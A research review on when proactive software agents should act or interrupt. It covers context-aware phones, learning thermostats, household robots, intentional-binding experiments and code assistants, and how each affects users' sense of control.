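The rule is still the usual starting point for proactive agents, but designers often leave its terms unspecified. *Time and Space* (2026) proposes that a personal agent should raise an unfinished matter, such as an unpaid ticket, only if the deadline is near, the matter is still open, and the expected value of acting outweighs the disruption of interrupting the user. It leaves others to specify both quantities.

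In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, Tao An (2026) surveys research on the timing of such interventions and finds this gap throughout the field. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers worked out the cost of interruption rigorously but had no software that could do much with it. Agents built since 2024 can do far more, but An finds that their designers treat the cost term "only in fragments". One system penalises false alarms, while others consider mental load, breaches of social rules, or computing time, and none combines them. The user's sense of control is not among these four factors, so an agent could include them all and still give no weight to taking a decision away from its user.

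An considers evaluation the main obstacle. Health apps can learn when to send a prompt by randomly varying its timing and measuring a validated outcome soon afterwards. A general assistant has no equivalent outcome, so developers have no agreed measure of success to train it on.

People's judgements of whether an intervention was acceptable are one possible substitute. *HALO* (2026) collected such judgements for several models and compared pairs of models at the same moments in the same scenarios. One Gemini model intervened about 29 percentage points more often than another, and people judged its behaviour acceptable about 15 points less often. It gained about 6 points from interventions that people accepted, but lost about 21 by intervening where they would have accepted silence. In a pair of Qwen models, with a similar increase in interventions, acceptability rose by about 14 points because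 the quieter model had too often failed to help. *HALO* warns that these comparisons don't isolate the effect of intervening more. An overall judgement of acceptability also can't show whether a person objected to the timing, the advice or the loss of control.

*Jarvis* (2026) comes closer to separating the effects of timing and permission. Its speech agent joined group discussions of research papers. In the first part, it spoke as soon as it had something to say. In the second, it raised a virtual hand and waited for the lead participant's permission. Ratings for being "not intrusive" rose from 3.57 to 4.70, but ratings for whether the agent spoke at an appropriate moment were similar in both parts. This suggests that asking permission matters even when it does little to improve the timing. However, the raised-hand part always came second, so participants may have just grown used to the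 agent.

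## Phones and home devices that change their own settings

LookOut acted while its user was reading a message on the screen, but a phone often changes its settings inside a pocket or a bag. If it mutes itself as its owner walks into a lecture, she doesn't have to remember to, but she may not know it is silent until she finds missed calls. A thermostat can likewise change the temperature while everyone is asleep or out. People can't answer a question or press "cancel" on a device they aren't looking at, so what they agreed to beforehand matters a great deal.

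### The same phone services at three levels

In 2003 Louise Barkhuus and Anind Dey tested whether context-aware phone services make people feel less in control. In *Context-Awareness and Mobile Devices*, Dey and Häkkilä (2008) call a system context-aware if it uses information about a person's situation, such as her location or the people nearby, to provide something relevant to her task. Such a system need not learn from her behaviour. For example, a phone could follow a fixed rule to mute itself in lecture halls.

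Barkhuus and Dey compared three levels of interactivity. With "personalization", users specify how the phone should behave in a given situation, such as staying silent during a lecture on Tuesdays from ten to twelve. With "passive context-awareness", the phone tells users about their situation, such as that they have entered a lecture hall, and they decide what to change. With "active context-awareness", the phone changes its own behaviour, going silent when they enter the hall.

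A phone that follows a user's rule to mute itself at ten o'clock on Tuesdays may behave identically to one that mutes itself based on her past behaviour. Neither asks her first, but only the phone with the rule is following an instruction she gave.

In the study Dey and Häkkilä describe, participants received descriptions of several services, some real and some hypothetical. Each day they reported how they would have used each service, whether it would have been useful, and what reservations they had. Everyone evaluated the same services, but each of three groups received them at only one of the three levels. The researchers also interviewed participants at the end.

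Some services raised questions of privacy as well as control. *Location-Based Services for Mobile Telephony*, a companion paper, distinguishes services in which other parties track the user from services in which the device only needs its own position. A phone that sends a woman's location to her friends would be providing a tracking service, while one that mutes itself in a lecture hall need not share its location with anyone.

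### Less felt control, but a preference for automation

People in both context-aware groups felt less in control than people who chose their own settings. Participants still preferred the context-aware services, although Barkhuus and Dey had expected them to prefer choosing their own settings. The researchers concluded that people will accept a large degree of autonomy in a service if its usefulness "is greater than the cost of limited control", according to *User experience of automation on context-aware applications*, a blog post that quotes the paper at length.

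The result for the passive services is surprising because users still made every decision. One possible reason is that the phone determined when to prompt them. Another is that participants had to imagine a phone that always tracked their location, and they worried that service providers and others could use this information to follow their movements. Some of the lost control they reported may have been unease about being watched.

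Each group evaluated only one level, so the preference is a difference between groups, not a choice individuals made between versions. Someone who liked the self-muting phone might have liked her own Tuesday rule even more if she had tried both.

Even so, the study is good evidence that felt control and preference can move in opposite directions. People may like an automatic feature without feeling in control of it, so designers can't assume that a low rating for control means people want the feature removed. In terms of the expected-utility rule, participants behaved as if losing control made a service less valuable to them, but a useful enough service could make up for that loss.

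Dey and Häkkilä explain the trade-off by pointing out that a mobile phone owner already loses some control because other people can reach her anywhere and at any time. A caller can interrupt her in a lecture, for example. She loses a different kind of control when the phone mutes itself, because automatic muting replaces her own decision about a call. But if the phone mutes itself at the right moments, it may give back some of the control she lost to callers.

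Participants had other reservations, especially about the more proactive services. They didn't see how they would know that the phone was doing something for them, what it was doing, or why. They also worried about being overloaded if several services interrupted them at once. Better feedback would help them understand what the phone was doing but could add to the overload, since every notice of an automatic change is another interruption.

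Although participants had preferred the context-aware services and seemed willing to give up control, Barkhuus drew a more cautious lesson in *The Context Gap*, a doctoral dissertation that includes this study. The title refers to the gap between what sensors can register and what a situation means to the people in it. A sensor may establish that four people are in a room, but not whether they are holding a job interview or playing cards. Barkhuus considered this gap impossible to close and found that it made more autonomous technology feel more intrusive. Barkhuus therefore wanted to return much of the control to users. The dissertation recommends that context-aware software inform people instead of acting for them, and that users describe their own context and define the actions the software takes.

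### Reactions to services that people only imagined

Descriptions of a service usually show it working correctly, so participants can estimate its benefits but have to imagine the errors themselves. A participant told that a phone will mute itself in lectures probably imagines it doing that, and not staying silent afterwards so that she misses a call from her daughter's school. Barkhuus and Dey warned that people who initially liked the active services might become frustrated by their lack of control and eventually turn them off.

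People may also overestimate their discomfort when they only imagine using a self-muting phone. Participants who had never owned one had no chance to get used to it, as Norman expected people to do with agents, so their ratings could be higher or lower than the ones they would give after a year.

Dey and Häkkilä acknowledge that much of the research at the time relied on hypothetical or simulated systems. They argue that only long-term use in real life can show which features people like, which they merely tolerate, and when a feature becomes annoying. Similarly, one of Barkhuus's four design rules is that researchers should re-evaluate context-aware applications in real surroundings after people have used them for some time.

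Some evidence suggests that people's answers depend on how researchers ask. Khalil (2006), in *Context-Aware Telephony and Its Users*, compared a survey about sharing personal information with questions that people answered on a handheld computer during their ordinary day. In the survey, participants filled in tables showing what they would share with whom, where, and during which activity. Khalil concluded that surveys were unreliable for measuring privacy concerns. That finding may not apply to felt control, but it is a reason to be cautious about ratings people give when they are far from the situation being rated. The daily reports in the 2003 study were closer to everyday life than a single questionnaire would have been, though participants were still reporting on services they had not used.

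### A phone that followed its owner's calendar

In *Improving Cell Phone Awareness by Using Calendar Information*, Khalil and Connelly gave people a simulated phone that changed its own settings. Eleven students at Indiana University carried the device, a handheld computer, for five working days, and ten completed the study. Each morning they entered the day's activities in its calendar and chose a setting for each: Loud, Normal, Quiet (vibrating) or Off. The device then switched between the settings by itself.

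It also simulated calls at random times. After each alert, the participant judged whether the setting had been appropriate and recorded where she was and what she was doing. The simulated calls made real noise, so a wrong setting could embarrass her in class.

The device simulated 340 calls, and participants evaluated 85 per cent of them. They rated the setting appropriate in 87 per cent of those cases, inappropriate in 9 per cent, and inexact but acceptable in the rest. Most errors occurred when participants were between activities or doing something unplanned, such as having a conversation.

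The calendar was much worse at predicting what participants were doing. It correctly predicted 62 per cent of their activities and got 29 per cent wrong, and the other 9 per cent were spontaneous. A wrong prediction did little harm if the planned and actual activities called for the same setting. For example, the phone could ring normally whether someone was doing homework as planned or watching television instead. Accuracy rose to 93 per cent when Khalil and Connelly left out loosely structured activities at home, such as eating and relaxing.

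All the participants said they would use such a feature on their own phones. On a scale from 1 (very useful) to 6 (annoying), 40 per cent gave it a 1 and the rest gave it a 2. "I like how it changes state without you having to tell it to," said one participant, adding that they always forgot to turn their phone off in class.

### Whether Khalil's participants felt in control

Khalil reports in the abstract that people were willing to use automatic phone configuration and "do not feel a loss of control", which seems to contradict Barkhuus and Dey. But the chapter on the calendar phone contains no rating of how in control people felt. Khalil assessed indirectly how much control people would give up, mainly by asking whether they would use the feature and under what conditions. Their willingness to use it is weak evidence that nobody felt a loss of control, because Barkhuus and Dey had found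 that people can want a service and still feel less in control of it.

The conditions participants set suggest that control did matter to them. All wanted the phone to notify them of at least some changes. Two wanted to know before any change, two cared only about a switch to Loud, and three cared only about a switch to Off, which would otherwise have left them with no sign that calls weren't getting through. When Khalil asked whether they would still use the service if they had no say in which setting went with which activity, 40 per cent said no.

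Khalil describes the phone as actively context-aware because it changed its settings without asking. But participants had specified how it should behave during each activity, which also fits Barkhuus and Dey's definition of personalisation. The phone inferred very little, since it used what the owner had typed that morning to apply the settings she had chosen. The study therefore supports automating a user's own rules more than it supports software that works out the rules for her.

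People disagreed about the right setting, so it makes a practical difference whose rule the phone follows. The table gives counts of the settings that participants chose for three common activities.

| Activity | Loud | Normal | Quiet | Off | Share with the most popular setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 8 | 57 | 2 | 0 | 85% |
| Class | 1 | 0 | 18 | 29 | 60% |
| Meeting | 2 | 25 | 23 | 6 | 45% |

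A phone that gave everyone the most popular setting would match participants' choices in 85 per cent of homework sessions but in fewer than half of the meetings. Disagreement between participants may be slightly overstated, because each defined "Normal" for themselves and one had set it to match "Quiet". Individuals were far more consistent than the group, with a predictable setting for 89 per cent of their activities.

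Khalil and Connelly took this consistency as a sign that software could take over choosing the settings after an initial period. That would make the phone more like the MIT mail agents and save the owner a chore each morning. It could also remove the arrangement that four of the ten participants considered essential, unless the phone showed them the rules it had learned and let them change those rules.

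### Tasks and errors in the two phone studies

Khalil's participants judged a single familiar setting that they could easily understand and had often forgotten to change, while Barkhuus and Dey's participants considered a range of services, including some that depended on their location. The concern about tracking did not arise in the calendar study, where the information came from entries participants had made themselves.

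Errors also mattered less to Khalil's participants than they would to people using their own phones. The researchers told them to treat every call as coming from an anonymous caller, so they lost nothing by missing one. Participants missed 31 per cent of calls at first, and when they later evaluated missed calls, they judged the setting inappropriate in only 14 per cent of cases. One participant said that having a phone ring in a meeting was worse than missing a call. That participant might have felt differently about a call from a hospital. Khalil and Connelly recognised the problem and planned to repeat the experiment with real phones.

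People other than the owner may also want a say in whether a phone rings. Khalil describes an earlier system by Stefan Marti and Chris Schmandt in which everyone in a conversation wore a finger ring that vibrated when one of them received a call. Anyone could block the call anonymously by touching a button on the ring. Khalil proposed a phone that would adopt the setting of most of the phones around it, so that it would go silent in a quiet cinema. Both designs protect bystanders by taking some control from the owner. Someone who objects to her phone muting itself might find it harder to object when many strangers would otherwise hear it ring.

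### Homes that learn from their occupants

The Nest Learning Thermostat, introduced in 2011, resembled Eager more than either of these phones did, because it inferred its rules from ordinary use. Its owner turned a dial to make the house warmer or cooler. The thermostat recorded the temperature and the time, and built a weekly schedule from the patterns it found. If someone turned the heating up at seven on several mornings, the thermostat would begin to do this itself.

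She might also turn the heating up at noon one Wednesday because her son is at home with a fever. The thermostat has no record of the fever, so it may treat the change as a one-off or start warming an empty house every Wednesday. Schmidt and Herrmann's motion-sensor lamp posed the same problem, but the thermostat's owner may not find out whether the thermostat has added the change to its schedule until the following week.

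In 2013 Rayoung Yang and Mark Newman reported interviews with 23 people who had lived with a Nest thermostat, ten of whom also kept a diary for three weeks. People liked the thermostat overall but found its intelligent features less useful and less intuitive than they had expected. It couldn't recognise what they intended when they adjusted it, and they had trouble understanding how it worked. Some found ways around these problems, but there was a limit to what they could do without help from the thermostat.

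Overriding a learning thermostat is more complicated than overriding an ordinary one, where turning the dial changes only the temperature. On a learning thermostat, the same adjustment may also affect next week's schedule. A user who understands this may hesitate to change the temperature for one evening, in case the thermostat records it as a lasting preference. She can still turn the dial whenever she likes, but less casually. In a shared house, the schedule may also combine the habits of someone who is always cold with those of someone who is always hot.

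In 2018, Amazon introduced Hunches, a feature of its voice assistant Alexa that learns how a household usually leaves its lights, locks and other connected devices. When someone says good night to Alexa while the living-room light is still on, Alexa can mention the light and ask whether to turn it off. The light stays on unless the person says yes.

In January 2021 Amazon added an option that let Alexa act on some hunches without asking. Users who turned it on no longer had to answer a question every night, but Alexa's changes now stood unless they objected, as with the program that renames photographs first and reports afterwards. The risk is small with a lamp, because someone who is still reading when Alexa turns it off can turn it back on.

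### Household robots and the people behind them

In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked how people would feel about four kinds of household robot. Their 21 participants watched a 90-second video of a robot, the Hello Robot Stretch, doing household tasks. They then read about four versions of it and answered six questions about each, covering control, intention, predictability, free will, decision-making and responsibility. Yang and colleagues averaged the answers into a sense-of-agency rating from 1 to 5. This questionnaire is closer to a measure of felt control than to the timing tests psychologists use in laboratories.

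The robots differed in whether they acted autonomously and whether a third party programmed or operated them. Yang and colleagues counted the manufacturer as a third party if it had written the robot's program. In their statistical model of the ratings, a robot that the user controls remotely scores 3.365. The model subtracts 0.865 if the robot acts autonomously and 1.996 if a third party is involved, but adds back 0.980 if both are true.

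| Robot | Calculation | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| The user controls it remotely | 3.365 | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it by demonstration, and it then acts autonomously | 3.365 − 0.865 | 2.5 |
| A professional operator controls it remotely | 3.365 − 1.996 | 1.4 |
| It acts autonomously on the manufacturer's program | 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 | 1.5 |

Yang and colleagues concluded that a third party's involvement reduces the sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy does. This is clearest for remotely controlled robots, which were rated about 2 points lower when a stranger operated them instead of the user. When a third party was involved, operated and fully autonomous robots received similar ratings.

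The gap is much smaller for robots that act autonomously. Replacing the user's teaching with the manufacturer's program lowers the rating by about 1 point (1.996 − 0.980). Changing a robot from one the user controls to one she has taught to act by itself lowers it by 0.865 points. The most important choice for designers of automatic devices, whether to let users write the rules, therefore affects the rating about as much as automation itself.

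The descriptions also differed in other ways that could affect how much control participants felt. Participants read that the fully autonomous robot might start some tasks without a command if it perceived a need. The robot they could teach came with a controller for taking over if they were dissatisfied. It may have been rated higher partly because users could override it, or because it didn't act unasked, and not only because they had a part in programming it.

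Trust in the operator reduced the effect of having a third party control the robot. In the model, participants who trusted the operator gave ratings 1.25 points higher, which raises the professionally operated robot from 1.4 to 2.6, about level with the robot the user taught. Some participants also thought that buying a robot increased their sense of agency, because choosing to own it made them responsible for what it did. On that view, people can keep some sense of agency over actions they neither programmed nor carried out.

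### How risk changed what people wanted

Yang and colleagues also asked participants to rank the four robots for various tasks, and analysed the rankings for six of them. The two autonomous robots were the most popular for watering plants and bringing in the mail. More than 90 per cent of the people who stressed that these tasks were low-risk ranked one of the two first. Participants most often gave last place to the robot they would control themselves or the one a professional would operate.

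As in the study by Barkhuus and Dey, people did not always prefer the option that made them feel most in control. The robot that gave them the strongest sense of agency was among the least wanted for the plants, probably because it would save them little effort. Some participants also doubted that they could control it well. The robot they could teach was a popular compromise. One participant called fetching the mail "a benign task" but still didn't want to give up all autonomy, and another liked being able to teach the robot, test it and correct it from a distance.

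For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching prescribed medication, participants overwhelmingly preferred the robot they would control and ranked the fully autonomous one last. "I only trust myself here," one wrote. Half of the participants mentioned the high risk and said they wanted a stronger sense of agency. Participants also wanted to be more involved when the helper was a robot than when it was a person, so the danger of the task doesn't fully explain their caution.

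The other two tasks, feeding a dog and playing board games with an ill mother while the user was away, show that people may want a human in control for reasons unrelated to agency. Participants most often chose to operate the robot themselves. They were divided on the next best option, with 43 per cent preferring a robot they had taught to one with a professional operator. One compared the operator to a pet sitter. Another thought an elderly mother would feel less lonely if a person, even a stranger, controlled the robot. These participants accepted a robot that rated low for their own sense of agency because they were thinking about the mother or the dog.

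These results come from a small, unusual group of 21 people whom Yang and colleagues recruited at an American university. Eighteen were women, all were between 18 and 34, nearly all had some college education, and few had any everyday experience with robots. Like many of Barkhuus and Dey's participants, they responded to descriptions, so they had not experienced mistakes such as overwatered plants.

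Even in this group, a single autonomy setting for a robot would have suited few people, as with the mail agents' do-it threshold. Someone who wants the robot to water the plants unasked may want to guide its arm herself when it makes the child's snack. Even if she could set its autonomy for each task, she would have to foresee which tasks were risky. Fetching the mail seems harmless, but the robot could bring in a parcel of peanuts and leave it where the child can reach it.

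## Laboratory measurements of the sense of agency

The people who rated household robots had read about each robot and had time to consider their answers. Psychologists can also measure the sense of agency without asking people about it, by using intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the time between a voluntary action and its effect. If binding weakens when software helps someone, she may feel less strongly that she caused the result, whether or not she would say so.

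### How the timing test works

A participant watches a small clock whose single hand goes round every 2.56 seconds. She presses a key whenever she likes, and a tone follows a quarter of a second later. She then reports where the hand was when she pressed the key or, in other trials, when she heard the tone. Because people misread a moving clock even when the two events aren't paired, she also does trials with only the key press or only the tone. Researchers typically repeat each kind of trial about 40 times and average the errors.

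The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation:

| Event | Reported time when it occurs alone | Reported time when the press causes the tone | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | 5 ms too early | 10 ms too late | 15 ms towards the tone |
| Tone | 10 ms too late | 30 ms too early | 40 ms towards the press |

The total binding is 15 + 40 = 55 milliseconds. The press and the tone are actually 250 milliseconds apart. Her errors when each event occurs alone would make the gap 265 milliseconds, but when the press causes the tone, she places them only 210 milliseconds apart.

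In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported that people judged the gap between a voluntary finger movement and the tone that followed it to be shorter than it was. When the finger moved involuntarily, the gap seemed longer than it was. Psychologists therefore began to treat a shorter judged gap as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

In a simpler version of the test, the participant estimates the gap in milliseconds. She doesn't have to watch a clock, so researchers can use this version when the task is on the screen. But someone who estimates a 400-millisecond gap at 350 may underestimate every short interval. *The sense of agency in near and far space*, a 2026 comment on methods, argues that researchers can't treat such an underestimate as binding without comparing it with a suitable baseline.

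### A mouse pointer that helps

In 2012 Coyle, Moore and colleagues introduced both versions of the test to research on human-computer interaction in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*. Their second experiment varied how much a computer helped with pointing. The 24 participants whose results they analysed moved a mouse pointer from the centre of the screen to a target on the left or right, whichever they chose. A beep sounded 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds after they hit the target, and they estimated the delay.

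Software pulled the pointer towards the nearer target. With mild or medium help, it did so only while the participant was moving the mouse, but with high help the pointer travelled to the target even if she stopped moving the mouse.

On average, participants underestimated the gap by 16.8 milliseconds with no help and 16.3 with mild help. They overestimated it by 9.9 milliseconds with medium help and 4.5 with high help. Between neighbouring levels, only mild and medium help differed significantly. Coyle and colleagues concluded that people keep a strong sense of agency up to a certain level of help and then lose much of it. Participants' comments suggested that they had noticed even the mild help, so knowing they were being helped did not by itself weaken the effect.

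The evidence for such a tipping point is fairly weak. The drop was about 26 milliseconds, while the standard deviation at each level was 70 to 86, and the test across all four levels only just reached significance. With so few levels, a steep but smooth decline could also look like a sudden drop. The software almost never misjudged which target a participant wanted, so the experiment can't show how wrong help affects agency.

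### An autopilot that takes over one step at a time

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory who had no particular expertise in flying. Participants supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on its path, someone or something had to choose a new heading, dial it in and press a button to engage it. The software took over one more of these steps at each level:

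| Level | Chooses the heading | Dials it in | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| 2 | Software | Participant | Participant |
| 3 | Software | Software | Participant |
| 4 | Software | Software | Software |

A message reporting whether the manoeuvre had worked appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the button press, and participants estimated the delay. After nine trials at each level, they also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3.

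This time the decline was gradual, with estimated delays growing longer and ratings falling with every step the software took over. The level of automation accounted for about 69 per cent of the variation in the estimates and 79 per cent in the ratings, excluding stable differences between people.

The first three levels are the most informative, because participants pressed the same button in all of them. They judged the delay longer when they had not chosen the heading, and longer still when they had not dialled it in either. Level 3 is much like the renaming program that lists every new name above an "apply" button, because the user has the final say but has done none of the work leading up to it. This may partly explain why Eager's users were uncomfortable with a takeover they had started themselves. Level 4 is harder to compare, because participants did not press a button and judged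 the delay from a green light instead.

The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because Coyle and colleagues increased the strength of one kind of help, whereas Berberian and colleagues removed a whole part of the task at each level of automation. The timing is also puzzling, because automation had no significant effect at Berberian's shortest delay, 0.75 seconds, yet all the delays in Coyle's pointing experiment were shorter. Berberian and colleagues suggest that the range of delays in which binding occurs depends on the task. If so, a designer couldn't take a safe level of help from one task and apply it to another.

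They also found that the two measures were correlated, at −0.84 on average, and took this as support for using binding to measure agency. But they calculated each person's correlation from only four levels of automation. Any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across four levels, even if they respond to different things.

*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes a proposal that operators who no longer feel responsible for what a system does are slower to understand a failure and take back control. If so, this decline in the sense of agency could be dangerous even when operators don't mind it.

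### Telling a computer what to do

A person who gives a computer an instruction decides what to do but leaves the action to the machine. Didion and colleagues studied this in two online experiments. In the first, 36 people pressed a key, which produced a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved in that direction. Participants underestimated the time between the key press and the beep. Their estimates of the time between the beep and the voice were about right on average, and they overestimated the time between the voice and the movement.

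The second experiment replaced the square with a ghost that collected or lost points, and removed the beep. In some rounds, the fifty participants pressed an arrow key to send the ghost left or right, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose a direction at random. Didion and colleagues used time estimates to measure participants' feeling of agency, and measured their considered judgement of agency by asking how far they thought they had caused the movement.

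The two measures gave different answers:

| Measure | Arrow key (participant chooses) | Space bar (computer chooses) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling: gap from key press to voice | Binding | Binding, with no significant difference from the arrow key |
| Feeling: gap from voice to movement | No binding | No binding, with no significant difference from the arrow key |
| Judgement: "I caused the movement" | Mostly strong | Mostly weak, even when the ghost won points |

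Participants therefore seemed to feel that they had made the computer speak, but not the ghost move. But when asked, they took credit for the movement if they had chosen its direction. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want users to take responsibility for their instructions can't rely on users' instinct, and should make users stop and reflect.

A weakness of the result for the ghost's movement is that the second gap began with the computer's voice, not a voluntary action by the participant. Most accounts of binding would predict little or no binding across that gap, however responsible she felt. Asking her to estimate the whole time from key press to movement would have been a more direct test.

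The experiments also had no condition in which participants moved the ghost themselves, so they can't show that giving commands weakens the sense of agency compared with acting directly. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2022 review, does report that people had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. It also describes an experiment in which participants had a stronger sense of agency when they had more options. That fits the judgements in the ghost game. However, ordering a person to act may raise questions of blame that ordering a ghost doesn't.

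### Agency, causation or good timing

All these conclusions depend on whether binding measures agency. Critics argue that people may judge two events as closer together simply because they believe one caused the other, or because they can predict when the events will happen.

In *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012), Buehner compared people who caused a flash themselves with people who watched a machine cause it. PsyPost's *causation warps our perception of time* reports that both groups expected the flash earlier than a third group that saw no cause, with no significant difference between the first two. People who watched the machine therefore showed the effect on timing without intending to cause the flash.

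Suzuki and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with virtual reality in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019). Participants pressed a virtual button, watched a replay of their own hand pressing it, or saw the button go down by itself. Binding was as strong when they watched the replay as when they pressed the button, although they reported more agency when they pressed it.

Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023), in *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding*, focused on predictability. In many earlier experiments, participants knew when they were about to press a key but not when someone or something else would move their finger. Kong and colleagues made a cross vanish from the screen as a warning, both before participants pressed the key themselves and before an experimenter pushed their finger down.

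Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, defended the traditional view. They repeated Suzuki's experiment three times, with 26 people each time, and found stronger binding for real presses than for replays in all three. The average estimates show the disagreement:

| Experiment | Participant presses | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, tone | 287 ms | 303 ms (finger pushed) | Inconclusive |
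| Kong and colleagues, light | 245 ms | 238 ms (finger pushed) | Evidence against binding |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, first | 271 ms | 335 ms (replay) | Binding |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, second | 315 ms | 351 ms (replay) | Binding |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, third | 378 ms | 410 ms (replay) | Binding |

Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that intention causes the effect. But a person's finger moves when it is pushed and not when she watches a replay, so both sets of results would make sense if the sensation of moving shortened the perceived gap, whether or not she intended to move. Kong and colleagues did find shorter estimates when the finger was pushed than when there was no movement, though the difference was clearer with the light than with the tone.

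Newer studies haven't settled the matter. *Motor beta oscillations contribute to the temporal binding effect* (2025) linked stronger binding to brain rhythms involved in movement, which supports a role for the motor system but not necessarily for intention. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026) could not reproduce binding. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) found similar binding whether people acted with a human or a computer partner, which suggests that binding mainly reflects predictability. Yet in pairs of humans, those who reported more agency also showed more binding. That relationship was absent with a computer partner, which is the case that matters for automation.

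The measure is also unreliable for individuals, so a company couldn't use it to identify which of its users felt out of control. *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* found that 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in another had average shifts in the wrong direction for either the action or its outcome.

The same objection applies to the flight experiment. A participant who only presses the last button may see the autopilot as the cause of the manoeuvre, and *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (2019) interprets the longer interval estimates as a sign that automation weakens the perceived link between an action and its effect. Participants' agency ratings also fell, so they probably did feel less agency. But the ratings are the evidence for this, and the timing data add little unless binding measures something the ratings miss.

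### From milliseconds to minutes

The longest delay in any of these automation experiments was 2.25 seconds, whereas an agent asked to reorganise a user's photographs might take five minutes. A 50-millisecond shift in the user's estimate of the delay is a fifth of a quarter-second gap but only one six-thousandth of five minutes, which is too small for anyone to detect.

A long task also has no single effect for researchers to time. The agent may open 200 photographs, create six folders and delete some duplicates, and the user may feel responsible for the folders but not for the deletions. She may look away, change her mind or check its progress halfway through. Researchers could still time the interval between her pressing "start" and the agent's first response, and they might well find binding there. But in the ghost game, participants showed binding for the computer's immediate response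 and none for what it did next.

The flight experiment offers a more useful idea for longer tasks: people's sense of agency may depend on their part in choosing and preparing an action as well as on who presses the button. Researchers could test this with an agent that works for minutes, but they would have to ask people about their sense of agency. Didion and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to personal agents.

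### Ratings of clarifying questions and a changing feed

Two studies from 2026 used ratings to study software that takes the initiative. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) tested a Google DeepMind tool that makes images, stories and videos. Before producing anything, it asks about details the user has left open, such as the mood of a scene, and offers several answers along with a "You Decide" button. It also shows its assumptions in a diagram that the user can edit.

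Eight of the researchers' colleagues used the tool for 30 minutes. They rated its effect on a scale from 1 (diminished) to 5 (increased), with 3 meaning no change. The averages were 4.09 for sense of agency, 3.89 for control, 3.22 for ownership of the work and 2.75 for authorship, meaning willingness to take public credit for it. All eight said the clarifying questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did.

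Cypher avoided questions in Eager because he found them tedious, but these participants seem to have valued being asked. They were asked about creative choices they might enjoy making, whereas questions in Eager would have been about a chore. Even so, one participant who had picked from options at every step felt no ownership of the result and was no longer sure it was what they had wanted. Someone choosing among a program's suggestions can control each decision and still not feel that the work is theirs. Wang and Pushkarna treat the results as exploratory because the study had no comparison group and participants rated their usual tools from memory.

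The other study, *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, did have a comparison group. Fourteen people used RED-REC, software that examined what they had been viewing in a social media feed, told them what dominated it, and suggested new directions. After they picked one, RED-REC gradually mixed in new posts. Another 14 people used a chat assistant that waited for them to ask for a change.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | AI starts the conversation | User starts the conversation |
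|---|---|---|
| Perceived control | 5.14 | 4.89 |
| Sense of agency | 5.43 | 4.07 |

The difference in control was not significant, and the study takes this as evidence that users did not feel less in control when the AI spoke first. But the groups were so small that the averages and their spread are compatible with anything from a loss of about half a point to a gain of about one point. The AI also only started the conversation. Participants tapped a button to see its analysis and chose a direction before the feed changed, whereas in Barkhuus and Dey's study, people felt less in control of phones that changed settings automatically.

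The higher agency score is statistically stronger but harder to interpret. One of its three questions was whether participants understood why the system recommended its content, and only RED-REC began by describing their feed to them. Another was whether they felt they were actively exploring. Half of the comparison group hadn't opened the chat within the first five minutes, some because they didn't know what to say, so they had less reason to agree. RED-REC's users may have given higher ratings because it explained the feed and suggested where to start, and a version that did both only when asked might have scored just as well.

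## Coding and data assistants that step in unasked

An assistant in a code editor can observe when a programmer pauses, runs code that fails, rejects a suggestion or saves finished work, and treat any of these events as a reason to offer help. Since 2024, researchers have tested such assistants with students and professional developers. Most of the assistants only send a message or show a notice, but one also writes in the user's file.

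### Completions that wait for the Tab key

Code completion is the most familiar help that programmers get without asking. The editor shows the likely next words or lines and inserts them only if the programmer presses Tab. Like Eager's green highlights, a completion is a prediction the programmer can ignore and keep working.

Newer tools infer more from a programmer's behaviour. *NES* (2025) describes a system that suggests her next edit from her recent ones, without instructions. Google's *Smart Paste* (2025) offers to fix code that she has just pasted. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a single model that suggests both completions and edits elsewhere in the file. In all of these tools, she must accept a suggestion before it is applied.

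Developers of these assistants judge them mainly by how often users accept their suggestions. Google's programmers accepted between 35 and 49 per cent of Smart Paste's suggestions, depending on the editor. The developers of NES reported 43 and 52 per cent, but they had multiplied the raw rates by 1.84, the average number of lines accepted at a time, so the raw rates were about 24 and 28 per cent.

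*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) also counts explicit cancellations, such as pressing Escape, as a likely sign of frustration. None of these figures shows whether programmers feel in control. *GazeCopilot* (2025) tested prompts generated from where programmers were looking and asked the programmers how much control they felt. It found no significant difference in perceived control between three versions, but this does not show that control was unaffected.

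### Pauses, errors and commits as triggers

A completion appears where the programmer is already typing, but an assistant that comments on the whole file has to decide when to interrupt, and bad timing can waste a lot of the programmer's time. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover when interrupted while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes when interrupted during work on architecture or security.

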